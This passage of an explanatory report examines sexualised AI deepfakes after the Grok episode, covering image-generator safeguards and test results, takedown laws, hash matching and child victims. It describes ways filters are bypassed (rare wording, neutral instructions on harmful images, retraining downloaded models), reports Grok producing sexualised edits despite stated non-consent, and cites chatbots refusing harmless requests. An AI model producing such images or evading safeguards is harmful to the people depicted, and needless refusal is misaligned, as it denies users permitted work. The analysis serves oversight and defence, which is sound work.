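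However, Dufresne would not use them himself, because the bill would give responsibility for private-sector privacy to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would also enforce a proposed online safety law. The Government of Canada (2026) says this would help with problems that involve both fields, such as synthetic content. The Grok case supports the idea well, since the same picture raises questions about both privacy and content moderation. The Department of Justice Canada adds that the bill would allow information sharing with foreign states under certain conditions, which could help with the cooperation that regulators promised in the joint statement.

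*Canada's Digital Super Regulator* (Geist, 2026) is much more critical. Geist, a law professor, objects that five government appointees would have to both regulate the largest online platforms and oversee how every organisation in Canada handles personal information. In a separate article, Geist (2026) argues that the new regulator would take years to establish, delaying the reform until "2030 or later". The government could have avoided much of this delay by giving the new powers to the existing Commissioner, whose office already has the staff and experience.

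Parliament also has to pass the bill. Two earlier bills to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules, introduced in 2020 and 2022, failed. Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, reported that the current bill was still pending on 19 September. If Geist's timetable is right, Dufresne will have to pursue any broken promises about Grok under the old law.

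## Which safeguards stop such pictures, and how can outsiders check them?

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada faulted X Corp. and xAI for describing their safeguards without showing that they worked. Every other company with an image generator faces the same demand for evidence under the joint statement's first two principles, robust safeguards and meaningful transparency. A company that runs its own generator can stop most forbidden pictures by combining several filters. In the few published tests, the share of forbidden pictures that still got through ranged from about 1% for ChatGPT to more than two thirds for Grok in January 2026, but the tests differ too much to rank the generators strictly. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home avoids almost all of these filters.

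### One request, layer by layer

Suppose again that a stranger uploads a woman's holiday photo and asks for a sexualised version. The company's first chance to prevent this comes when it chooses its training data. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report on one of ChatGPT's image generators, the company uses classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) to reduce harmful material in its data, including sexual content involving minors.

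Filtering training data works because models are bad at generating what the data lacks. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019 that could not produce nude men because it was trained only on pictures of women. But the paper also cites research on models that could generate child sexual abuse material after developers had filtered their training data. And removing nudity does not stop a model from generating people in bikinis, which appear in many ordinary holiday photos and in many of the Grok pictures.

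Developers can also train the model itself to refuse a forbidden request or answer it with a harmless picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test using 3,112 prompts that the company wrote to produce forbidden images, including violent and sexual ones. With the filters switched off, the standard mode produced a forbidden image 22.0% of the time. A slower "thinking" mode, which OpenAI had trained to steer such requests towards safe pictures, produced one 6.7% of the time.

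*Modal Aphasia* (2025) demonstrates a weakness in this training, using feet as a harmless stand-in. Several models trained to refuse to draw feet usually did refuse when a prompt contained the ordinary word, but all except one always complied when it contained a rare expression for the same thing. Developers cannot test for such an expression if they have never heard it.

The next layer is a separate check of the prompt before the model draws anything. In OpenAI's test of the standard mode, this check caught 77.2% of the requests that led to forbidden images. Its main difficulty is that the same words can be innocent or abusive. "Put her in a bikini" is a normal instruction from a swimwear shop that has hired the woman in the photo, but the wording doesn't show whether she agreed.

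The company can also check the uploaded photo. OpenAI compares uploads with known child sexual abuse images and runs a classifier to find new ones. These checks work best when the photo is already illegal or explicit, and the holiday photo is neither. The company therefore has to check the photo and the request together, which OpenAI lists among its safeguards for Images 2.5.

Many filters seem to rely too heavily on the wording of the request. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired 660 images, half of them harmful, with nine editing instructions each. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT refused 87.1% and 81.6% of the harmful instructions. They refused only 24.2% and 22.4% of requests that paired a harmful image with a neutral instruction, such as improving the quality. Both systems were much better at noticing sexual images than other harmful ones, which the researchers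 attribute to long experience with nudity filters.

None of these checks can establish consent. The simplest solution is to refuse every sexualised edit of a photo that shows a realistic person, though the swimwear shop would then have to use other software.

Another program can examine the finished picture before the user sees it. This output check does not depend on how the user worded the request, and in OpenAI's test it caught 87.3% of the forbidden images, compared with 77.2% for the prompt check. Together the two checks caught 658 of 685, or 96.1%, and missed 27. If their errors were unrelated, they would have missed about 20 (12.7% × 22.8% × 685). Some pictures are apparently hard for both checks to catch, so a third filter of the same kind would probably help less than its own catch rate suggests.

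Finally, a company can limit how many pictures each account makes, watch for repeated attempts and ban the people responsible. OpenAI says it monitors its services for attempts to sexualise children and reports the abuse material it finds. A ban comes too late for the first woman targeted, and the banned user may open another account. It can still prevent a lot of harm, because some people make these pictures in bulk. In the 4chan data analysed in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, the most prolific producer made 780 fabricated sexual images and videos.

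### Small failure rates and large numbers

People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one request in 10,000 would produce a sexualised picture of a real person without safeguards, there would be 400,000 such requests a week. The one-in-10,000 share is invented because OpenAI does not publish the real figure. The table compares a filter that misses 3.9% of these harmful requests, as OpenAI's combined checks did in the test, with a stricter one that misses half as many but wrongly blocks twice as many harmless requests. The rates for wrongly blocked requests are also invented.

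| | Ordinary filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden pictures missed each week | 3.9% of 400,000 = 15,600 | 1.95% of 400,000 = 7,800 |
| Harmless requests blocked each week | 0.1% of 4 billion = 4 million | 0.2% of 4 billion = 8 million |

Even the stricter filter lets through more than a thousand forbidden pictures a day. It also blocks about 500 more harmless requests for each additional forbidden picture it stops, because harmless requests are far more common. Many people would accept that trade-off, since a faked nude can ruin someone's life and a refused birthday card is a small nuisance. A company can improve the trade-off by applying the stricter filter only to edits of photos that show people. It can also ban persistent abusers to reduce the number of attempts. Halving attempts prevents as many forbidden pictures as halving the miss rate, without blocking more harmless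 requests.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports a trade-off between preventing unsafe outcomes and allowing acceptable requests. Outside testers attacked the image generator, and the company turned thousands of their conversations into automated tests. Adding refusals by the chat model to the other filters raised the share of safe outcomes from 95.5% to 97.1%, but cut the share of acceptable requests that the system correctly allowed from 94.1% to 85.6%. Unsafe outcomes fell by about a third, while wrongful refusals more than doubled. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because the testers had chosen difficult requests.

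Other researchers have found similar problems:

- Yang and colleagues found that Gemini wrongly blocked 14.0% of harmless edits and GPT 11.5%. On 200 everyday photos with no sensitive theme, the rates were only 3.6% and 0.7%. Both systems also refused about a fifth of the requests to blur or tone down harmful images, which would have made the images safer.
- In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of prompts, including some neutral ones about ethnic and religious groups. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%, so so many refusals are not inevitable.
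- *The Violation State* (2026) describes a chatbot that refused 116 of 120 harmless image requests after it had refused one earlier request in the same conversation. It refused none of 40 in fresh conversations. A picture of a coffee cup was among the requests it rejected every time.

These mistakes make strict filters unpopular, but most of them come from broad or clumsy rules, so they are a weak argument against a narrow rule on sexualised edits of real people.

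### What the tests have found

Journalists ran the most direct test of such edits. On 14 January 2026, X announced restrictions to stop Grok undressing real people in photos (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Nine reporters then gave the chatbot clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, telling it that the people shown had not consented. Reuters published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026).

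The table compares their results with those of OpenAI and of Yang and colleagues. The percentages for OpenAI's test are consistent with a sample of 193 prompts, but the company does not state the sample size.

| System | Harmful requests | Requests that produced a forbidden picture or an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, 14–16 January 2026 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| Grok, 27–28 January 2026 | 43 | 29 (67%) |
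| ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, same or similar prompts | Not stated | 0 |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, sexual content | About 193 | 0.5% or 1.0%, depending on the version |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, harmful edits of all kinds | 1,980 | 12.9% |
| GPT Image 1 Mini, harmful edits of all kinds | 1,980 | 18.4% |

The Reuters samples are small, and the fall from 82% to 67% could be chance. The comparison with rival chatbots is much stronger evidence, because they received much the same requests and declined all of them. Other companies could evidently block these edits in January, so xAI could hardly say the technology did not exist. In the first batch, Grok complied 17 times after reporters said they would use the picture to degrade the person, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the full report.

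xAI told the Canadian Commissioner that it had extended its block on such prompts to the chatbot on 14 January. Reuters got 29 sexualised pictures from it two weeks later, so the block was far from complete. The reporters did find that the public @Grok account had stopped producing the same flood, and they did not ask for full nudity. Their figures describe Grok in January, and xAI has changed its filters since. It also removed the deepfakes that Wired found on Grok's website in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

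OpenAI's rates are much lower, but the company wrote, ran and graded the test itself. If the sample was 193 prompts, one version of Images 2.5 failed once, the other failed twice, and the older Images 2.0 failed four times. OpenAI acknowledges that none of these differences is statistically significant. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%. The test also covered all sexual content, whether or not it showed a real person. OpenAI put compromising pictures of real people in an "other" category that also included religious satire. Between 1.5% and 1.6% of prompts in that category got through the new versions' safeguards.

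Yang and colleagues used a larger sample, but they recorded only whether a system returned an edited image, not whether the result was harmful, so their figures are not rates of deepfakes. Their instructions were general enough to apply to any picture. GPT allowed 31.5% of the harmful instructions on the everyday photos, but some of these instructions were paired with photos that had nothing harmful for them to act on. The study also tested older models than those in ChatGPT and Gemini today.

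Almost a year after the Grok episode, regulators therefore still have little evidence of how often a leading image generator makes sexualised pictures of real people, apart from the results of about a hundred requests by nine reporters.

### Downloadable models and undressing tools

Most of the layers described above run on the company's own computers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without a prompt check, an output check or an account. The effects of filtering the training data and of any training to refuse remain, but users can undo them by training the model further.

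Yang and colleagues measured part of this difference with Qwen, an image editor from the Chinese company Alibaba. The online version blocked only 7.2% of harmful instructions. The downloaded version blocked none of their 5,940 requests, harmful or harmless.

Downloadable models are the main source of such imagery on 4chan. *From Celebrities to Anyone* identified 24,105 fabricated sexual images and videos on one board over 41 days in early 2026. The Stable Diffusion family of models accounted for 42.4% of the fully AI-made images, and Wan, an Alibaba model, accounted for 66.5% of the videos. These shares are approximate because a commercial detector made the attributions.

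Filters on ChatGPT or Grok appear to be useful, even though determined abusers will use something else. At the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, Grok produced 24,105 sexualised pictures in a little over two hours. Many were less explicit than those on 4chan, but the comparison shows how much more abuse occurs when a tool is free, easy to use and built into a social network. Most people who asked @Grok for a bikini picture would probably not have installed a model to make one.

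It makes little sense to ask the operators of dedicated undressing apps and websites for robust safeguards, because they sell the pictures that a safeguard would block, some for as little as $0.06 each. Other companies have to make these tools harder to find and use. Ding and colleagues identify 11 kinds of technology that contribute to fabricated intimate images, including app stores, search engines, advertising platforms, payment firms and the sites where developers share models.

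App stores can test an app with a clothed photo of a consenting adult before they list it, and remove apps that advertise undressing people in photos. App stores have no control over websites, but payment firms can refuse to process a site's sales and search engines can stop listing it. US state attorneys general have written to both payment firms and search engines about this.

Sites that host models can refuse those made to imitate a particular person. In May 2025, Civitai, one of the largest, banned content that shows real people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found links to 1,451 sexual models on 4chan, of which 864 imitated a specific person, nearly always a famous woman. Almost all the links led to one archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models on that site at least once, but people could still download them there. Checking models before publication would therefore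 do more good than deleting them later. It would help celebrities most, because current tools can make a fake nude of an ordinary person from a single photo without a special model.

Abusers also move to other sites when one expels them. After Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, many members went to the site Mr. Deepfakes. This is a good reason for hosts, stores and payment firms to act together, though even a partial barrier should discourage people acting on impulse.

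Some researchers have tried to protect the photo itself. Before posting it, the woman adds noise too faint for people to see, which is supposed to spoil later edits. *BODYBENCH* (2026) tested such defences against tools that redraw the body and leave the face alone, and concluded that defences that work against other kinds of edit do not necessarily prevent undressing. The method also cannot protect photos that are already online, and it would be unfair to expect every woman to do this to her pictures.

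### What companies publish and what outsiders can check

A published usage policy can explain acceptable uses and the consequences of misuse, as the joint statement asks, but it shows little about whether the safeguards work. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba all prohibit sexual content in the policies that Yang and colleagues examined, but their online systems allowed between 14.8% and 38.1% of requested edits to explicit images, though some of those requests were to blur the images.

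Safety reports are more useful. OpenAI lists its own on a page called *Deployment safety*, including one for Images 2.6 and one for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. These reports describe the layers in plain language and give failure rates, so they meet much of the second principle.

OpenAI's reports are still hard to use for checking progress. In the April report on Images 2.0, forbidden images got past the filters in 0.9% of attempts. The later report on Images 2.5 gives 1.64% for Images 2.0, presumably because OpenAI had changed the test. It also omits the catch rate of each layer, so readers cannot tell which one improved. Neither report gives a rate for wrongly blocked requests, although OpenAI published one in 2025.

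A few additional numbers would make such reports much more informative:

- how many test requests involved photos of real people, and how many of those produced a sexualised picture;
- how many harmless requests the same filters blocked;
- how many real requests the company blocked in the past three months, and how many forbidden pictures it found afterwards;
- results on a fixed set of prompts that the company repeats for each new version.

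None of this would help anyone bypass a filter. Regulators could use the same numbers to apply the EU's test of "reasonable and adequate" measures.

The numbers a company publishes depend on its own counting, so independent auditors should check them. An auditor with access to the company's systems can write prompts that the developer has never seen, read the records of blocked requests and confirm that the tested filters are the ones customers get. BetaKit reports that X Corp. and xAI have promised the Canadian Commissioner independent audits. The public would benefit more if the Commissioner published the main results.

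Outsiders without access can check less, though still more than regulators have attempted so far. They cannot count the pictures people make in private chats, but anyone can submit requests and record the answers. The Reuters reporters avoided harming strangers by using their own photos. Yang and colleagues ran 23,760 tests on four systems for about $560 in fees and computing costs. Even a small privacy regulator could afford to repeat a test like theirs every few months, with photos of consenting adults, and publish the results by company. Testing has to be regular because companies change their models and filters without notice.

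### Why labels do not solve the problem

Companies often mention labelling in the same reports, but labels show viewers or investigators that AI made a picture and don't prevent anyone from making it. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, to its images. Because this record can disappear when people copy or repost a picture, OpenAI also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind.

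That information may clear the shopkeeper in the fake bribery video, but it does not undo the harm to a woman in a faked nude. A watermark could still help her prove the picture is fake and show which company's tool made it, so she knows whom to complain to. But people who run a downloaded model can leave the watermark out, and an undressing service has no reason to add one.

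## How can a person get a picture taken down?

When an image generator's safeguards fail, the woman in the picture usually has to get it removed herself. Reporting it to the platform is normally the fastest way. In the US and the UK, platforms now have 48 hours to take down a nude or sexual fake, but the US rule doesn't cover most of the bikini pictures that Grok made. The GDPR covers almost any picture of a recognisable person, but it gives a company a month to reply. Before making any request, she should save the web address, the date and a screenshot, because removing the picture may also remove her evidence.

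Before these deadlines existed, getting a picture taken down depended largely on the platform's goodwill. In March 2026, Baroness Owen, who pressed for the British deadline, told the House of Lords about Christina Trevanion, a television presenter who had struggled to get sexually explicit deepfakes of herself off the internet. Trevanion had told her, "It's too late for me" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

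### A report to the platform

The US deadline comes from the Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025. Platforms had a year to prepare, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing their duties on 19 May 2026. Under U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a removal request must be in writing and contain:

- her signature, or that of someone she has authorised;
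- enough information for the platform to find the picture;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is non-consensual, with any details that help the platform to decide;
- her contact details.

A person requesting removal does not have to prove that the picture is fake, because the removal duty covers both real and fabricated images. They do not need an account on the platform either, as the FTC points out in its guidance for businesses. The FTC also advises platforms to give every request a tracking number and to explain any refusal.

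The platform decides whether a removal request is valid. If the picture is still up after 48 hours, the person who requested removal can report the platform at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation. The Take It Down Act leaves enforcement of the deadline to the FTC, so the person cannot sue a platform under the Act for ignoring the request.

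US law defines an intimate picture by what it shows, such as uncovered genitals, a woman's bare nipple, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. So a woman whom Grok has put in a bikini probably cannot use the Act, even if the request had an obvious sexual purpose. The shopkeeper in the fake bribery video cannot use it either. The Act also covers only pictures published on a platform, not a fake that a user keeps in a private chat with an image generator.

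The UK's deadline took effect on 29 June 2026. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) requires the woman to declare that the picture is an intimate image shared without consent, that she is the person in it or acts for that person, and that her report is true to the best of her knowledge. The platform can refuse if it believes either of the first two points is wrong, and she can then use a fast-track complaints procedure. The British definition includes people shown in their underwear, so it covers more of the Grok pictures than the American one does, though it is less clear whether it covers pictures of people in bikinis.

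British law requires platforms to run "proportionate systems and processes" designed to meet the deadline, so one late removal is not automatically a breach. Ofcom (2026) promised to consult by the end of the year on how its codes of practice should reflect the new rule. Platforms have had to meet the deadline before Ofcom has settled its detailed advice on how to do so.

India sets a much shorter deadline. Its amended IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cut the time allowed for acting on a complaint about intimate imagery from 24 hours to two. The same rule covers impersonation, including "artificially morphed images" of the person who complains, so it could help the woman in the bikini picture and perhaps the shopkeeper.

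| | United States | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current deadline applies from | 19 May 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 20 February 2026 |
| Time to act on a person's report | 48 hours | 48 hours | 2 hours |
| Pictures covered | Nude or sexual images, real or fabricated | Intimate images, real or fabricated, including people in underwear | Nudity, sexual acts and impersonation, including morphed images |
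| Main risk for the platform | $53,088 per violation | Fines of up to 10% of global revenue | Loss of legal protection for hosting users' content |

### A request to erase personal data

A woman in the EU or the UK can also rely on Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure. She can write to any controller, including the company that runs the image generator, without using a special form or paying a fee. She has to identify the picture and explain why the company should delete it. The most useful ground is that the company has processed her data unlawfully, for example by sexualising her photo without a legal basis. If the company reasonably doubts who she is, it can ask for more information, but it should not routinely demand a passport.

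The company decides on an erasure request first. It must erase the data "without undue delay" and tell the person within one month what it has done. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must explain why within the first month. A month is a long time for a picture to stay in a public thread, so the person should send the erasure request and report the picture to the platform at the same time.

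The right to erasure covers much that the 48-hour rules don't. A person can ask for the deletion of a bikini picture, a defamatory video, a fake in a stranger's private chat, or the copy of their holiday photo that someone else uploaded. A company that has made the picture public must also take reasonable steps to tell other data controllers that the person wants links and copies erased.

Article 17 has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and for data needed for a legal claim. The legal claim exception could let a company keep a restricted copy for a court case while removing the picture from public view.

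### A complaint to a privacy regulator

If the company refuses or does not answer, she can complain to the regulator where she lives, where she works or where the breach took place. The complaint should include her request and any reply. The regulator investigates and can order the company to erase the picture. For a complaint about X, regulators elsewhere in the EU normally work through Ireland's regulator, which is the lead authority.

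The GDPR sets no deadline for a final decision. If the regulator has not told her about the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months, she can go to court to make it act. In urgent cases, a national regulator can impose temporary measures in its own country without waiting for the lead authority. Even Canada's quick investigation of Grok took almost five months. A regulator can force a company to change how it treats everyone, but for a woman who wants a single picture removed, a complaint to the regulator makes sense mainly after the other routes have failed.

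### Removal from search results

If the site that hosts the picture ignores her or hides its owner, she can ask search engines to stop showing it. The picture stays online but becomes much harder to find. Google accepts requests to remove explicit fakes under its own policy. In the UK, search services have had the same 48-hour duty as platforms since 29 June, and her request must include the same declarations. The US Act applies mainly to services that provide a forum for users' content, so it does not appear to cover ordinary search engines.

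In the EU, she can also ask a search engine to remove results from searches for her name, a right that the CJEU recognised in *Google Spain* (2014). The search engine weighs her privacy against the public's interest in the information, and must reply within the GDPR's one-month limit. A person who argues that the information is false must provide evidence that it is manifestly inaccurate, but doesn't need a court judgment first (*TU and RE v Google*, 2022). A bikini fake is easy to disprove with the original photo, but the shopkeeper may find it much harder to prove that he never took the bribe.

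### A court order

A court can order a platform or an individual to remove a picture and not publish it again. The person in the picture has to show a good legal claim, such as misuse of private information in England. For an urgent order, she also has to show that she is likely to win at trial. English judges can grant an urgent order within days, or within hours in an emergency. If the poster is anonymous, she may first need another order that makes the platform identify the poster.

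Full court cases take far longer. Jess Asato waited almost five months just for xAI's defence, and the woman in the Russmedia case was still in court more than seven years after the advertisement appeared. Few people can afford to litigate for this long, but a lawyer's letter threatening to sue may be enough to persuade a legitimate company to take the picture down.

Only a court can realistically make the stranger delete the file on his computer. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates "image deletion orders" for England and Wales. After convicting someone of an intimate image offence, a judge could order him to destroy the picture and any other intimate pictures of the same woman. A judge who decided against an order would have to give reasons. The government had not brought this part of the Act into force by late August. The orders will not apply to offences committed before it takes effect,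 so they cannot help the women shown in pictures that users made with Grok last winter.

### How platforms recognise a copy

Removing one post does little if others have already copied the picture, as happened in the Russmedia case. Hash matching is meant to catch such copies. A program turns the picture into a short string of digits, called a hash or digital fingerprint. Platforms compare this hash with those of new uploads and can block a matching picture before anyone sees it.

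Adults can use StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL. They select the picture on their phone or computer, which calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of it. Only the hash, not the picture, goes to StopNCII and participating platforms. For pictures of people under 18, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service called Take It Down, which shares its name with the Take It Down Act. The FTC encourages platforms to send both services the hashes of pictures they have removed.

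The hash must still match after small changes to the picture. An ordinary file hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so image services use "perceptual" hashes, which summarise the pattern of light and dark. For photos, StopNCII uses PDQ, a perceptual hash of 256 bits (ones and zeros). A common setting treats two pictures as a match if no more than 31 bits differ, while unrelated pictures differ in about 128. Resizing a picture or saving it at lower quality usually changes only a few bits, but mirroring it or cropping it heavily can change well over 31.

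Newly generated pictures are a bigger problem for hash matching. If the stranger submits the same holiday photo and request again, the image generator may produce a different pose, body or background. The new picture would still be recognisable as the same kind of fake of the same woman, but its hash may not match, and she would have to find and report it separately. She also needs a copy of a picture before she can hash it, and sites that have not joined the scheme will not check for it.

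US and British law differ on how platforms must handle copies. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to identify and remove "known identical copies". Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) summarises this as a duty to remove "duplicates", which sounds broader. It is unclear whether "known" limits the duty to copies the platform is already aware of, but the FTC tells platforms they must look for copies. The British duty extends to content that the platform identifies as "the same, or substantially the same". That should include a cropped copy, but probably not a second fake made from the same photo.

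Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom's codes have recommended hash matching for certain services, including many that host pornography. A service can use another method if it can show that the method works equally well. UK ministers can also now set up an official register of intimate images and require platforms to remove the images on it, with penalties of up to £3 million, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026). The details depend on further regulations.

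### How well removal works

The best test of removal by a platform, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), predates the new deadlines. Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures on X, then reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after more than three weeks.

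The sample was small and limited to one platform, but the result is too lopsided to be chance. X could remove such pictures within about a day. The most likely explanation for the difference is that X could be held liable under US copyright law for ignoring a valid notice, while no comparable federal rule then applied to reports of intimate imagery. Repeating the experiment would show whether the Take It Down Act has eliminated this difference. Copyright can still help a woman whose holiday photo was a selfie, because she normally owns the rights in the original. If a friend took it, the friend would have to file the complaint.

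Official figures on how quickly platforms remove pictures are scarce. X Corp.'s count of 126 posts removed after reports from Canada does not measure how long people waited. In April 2026 the British minister Baroness Levitt said that Ofcom would be able to make services publish their average removal times, according to Parallel Parliament. But an average could hide long delays. If a platform removed 99 pictures after one hour and the hundredth after 100 days, its average would be about 25 hours, well within the 48-hour deadline. It would be more useful to publish the share of reports resolved within 48 hours and the share the platform refused.

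Enforcement has focused on obscure sites. In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies with "nudify" tools that appeared to have no removal process. The letters may give the agency a clear basis for penalties later, though they are not findings that the companies broke the law.

In the UK, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services by 26 October and opened investigations into the providers of two pornography services, which it did not name. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that several of the 25 were adopting StopNCII's system and that several services had blocked visitors from the UK. A block stops the woman's neighbours from coming across the picture, but people abroad can still see it, as can anyone in the UK who disguises their location. Ofcom's investigations concern hash matching and the older duty to remove illegal content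 swiftly, so they do not yet test the 48-hour rule.

### Do short deadlines remove too much?

Critics fear that platforms will delete lawful pictures to avoid penalties. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that the removal system may cover more content than the Act's criminal provisions. The Act's text supports this, because the criminal provisions for pictures of adults exclude matters of public concern and anything the person voluntarily exposed in public, but the removal provisions contain neither exception. A news photo of a naked protester might therefore be lawful to publish but still subject to a removal request.

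Platforms also have an incentive to delete pictures when a request is doubtful. If a platform thinks a request has a 5% chance of being valid, refusing it carries an expected penalty of up to 5% × $53,088, or about $2,650, while the Act protects the platform from liability if it removes the picture in good faith. The Act has no penalty for false requests and no procedure for the person who posted the picture to object, although US copyright law has both. Someone could use false requests to silence a journalist or harass a performer who makes pornography legally.

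The British rules are more balanced, since they explicitly let a platform reject a report, and users can complain if it removes their posts. Levitt told the Lords that the government was strengthening safeguards against malicious reports. StopNCII can also be misused, because nobody there sees the picture and a person could submit the hash of a harmless photo. Ofcom's codes deal with this by treating a match as a reason to assess the content, not as proof that it is illegal.

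A short deadline is still justified for intimate pictures. A moderator can usually tell quickly whether someone is naked, and does not have to work out whether the picture is real. A wrongly deleted picture can be restored on appeal, but a faked nude may spread too widely to remove within a weekend. A 48-hour deadline also leaves time for a person to review doubtful cases, which India's two-hour deadline often will not. The argument is much weaker for the wider category of "harmful content" in the joint statement's third principle, because some of those cases depend on facts, such as whether a shopkeeper took a bribe, that nobody can reliably establish in 48 hours.

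Congress could reduce the risk of abuse of takedown requests without giving victims less protection. It could let platforms hide a disputed picture within 48 hours, notify the person who posted it and restore it if the claim proves false. It could also penalize people who knowingly make false claims.

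## What extra protection do children need?

Children need stricter safeguards than adults. In the joint statement's fourth principle, the signatories ask organisations for "enhanced safeguards" and clear, age-appropriate information, but they describe neither. The safest technical rule is to refuse sexualised edits of every real person, because companies then do not have to guess who is under 18. Undressing apps have no such rule, so schools and parents also need to teach pupils that faking a nude of a classmate can be a crime.

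### How many children are affected

UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries, working with the anti-exploitation network ECPAT International and the police organisation INTERPOL. According to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), one child in 25 in some of these countries said that someone had turned their image into a sexually explicit deepfake in the past year. That is about 40 children in a national sample, so chance alone could shift the rate by more than a percentage point either way.

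UNICEF's figure of at least 1.2 million children is an extrapolation from a survey of only about 11,000. The researchers applied the survey's national rates to data on population and internet use. The true number could be higher, because children can't report fakes they don't know about.

US surveys give very different estimates of how many young people have been victims of deepfake nudes. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a study by a US non-profit that advises families on media, cites a 2025 report by the child-safety group Thorn in which 6% of young people said they were direct victims. Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens* reports a share of more than a third in a George Mason University survey of 557 people aged 13 to 18. The gap is too large to be chance, so the two surveys probably recruited or questioned teenagers differently. The higher figure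 is a poor basis for policy on its own.

Common Sense Media also surveyed 1,314 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in November and December 2025, just before the surge of Grok pictures. Eight percent (11% of boys and 4% of girls) said they had created AI-generated sexual content. Among those who had made it or knew someone who had, 63% said it showed themselves or people they knew. The definition included suggestive clothing and did not require a real person, so the share who have used AI to undress a classmate must be smaller than 8%. The participants also came from opt-in panels, which may not represent all teenagers.

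More children are asking for help with suspected fake sexual pictures of themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, and the helpline Childline run Report Remove, which lets under-18s report sexual pictures of themselves. According to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involved suspected fakes, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that the imagery in 268 of the 420 met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The child decides whether to call a picture fake, and some pictures may have been made with older kinds of photo editing rather than AI.

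IWF analysts also assess material from across the internet, and in 2025 they classed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. These were still a small share of all reports, according to IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026). IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 14%. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* gives a figure of 6,310 for the first half of 2026, but this covers only still images. It is 40% higher than the comparable 2025 figure of 4,512 still images. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

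The largest count comes from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to PBS, people and companies reported 440,000 AI-generated abuse images to its tipline in the first half of 2025, up from 4,700 in all of 2023. Reports also rise when companies search harder, so the number of images people made may not have risen ninetyfold. The estimate of about 23,000 sexualised Grok images of children can't be compared with these counts, because it includes swimwear pictures that might not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

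### How a child's case differs

An abuser with an image generator needs only an ordinary photo of a child to make a sexual picture of them. Abusers once had to persuade or threaten the child to get such a picture, and many still do so. The wider research project behind UNICEF's survey estimates that more than nine million children were pressured into sexual conversations or sharing images, according to The Next Web's *UNICEF study finds 60% of online child sexual abuse happens on social*.

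Schools and families publish many photos of children. In PCPD's *Reaching Out to the Community* (2025), a lawyer at Hong Kong's privacy regulator warns that people may download pupils' photos from public platforms to make malicious deepfakes. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, receives reports of sexual deepfakes that appear to use publicly available pictures.

The person who makes explicit AI images of a child is often a classmate. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used an undressing app to make explicit pictures of more than 30 girls from their social media photos. Common Sense Media reports that only one boy received a temporary suspension, and that girls had to keep attending classes with the boys who made the pictures. A middle school in Louisiana expelled a victim for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making explicit pictures of her. These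 tools are easy to find. In a survey covered by Education Week (2025), 71% of young people who had made deepfakes of others said they found the technology on social media, and 53% said they found it through a search engine.

Fellow pupils may see a fake long before any adult does, but they often keep quiet. The Decoder, reporting on a study of deepfake nudes in US schools, says students may fear the consequences for a friend who made the picture, while victims want to avoid reliving the abuse in legal proceedings. Some pictures circulate for months in private chats that platforms cannot see, so a removal form does little until someone reports them.

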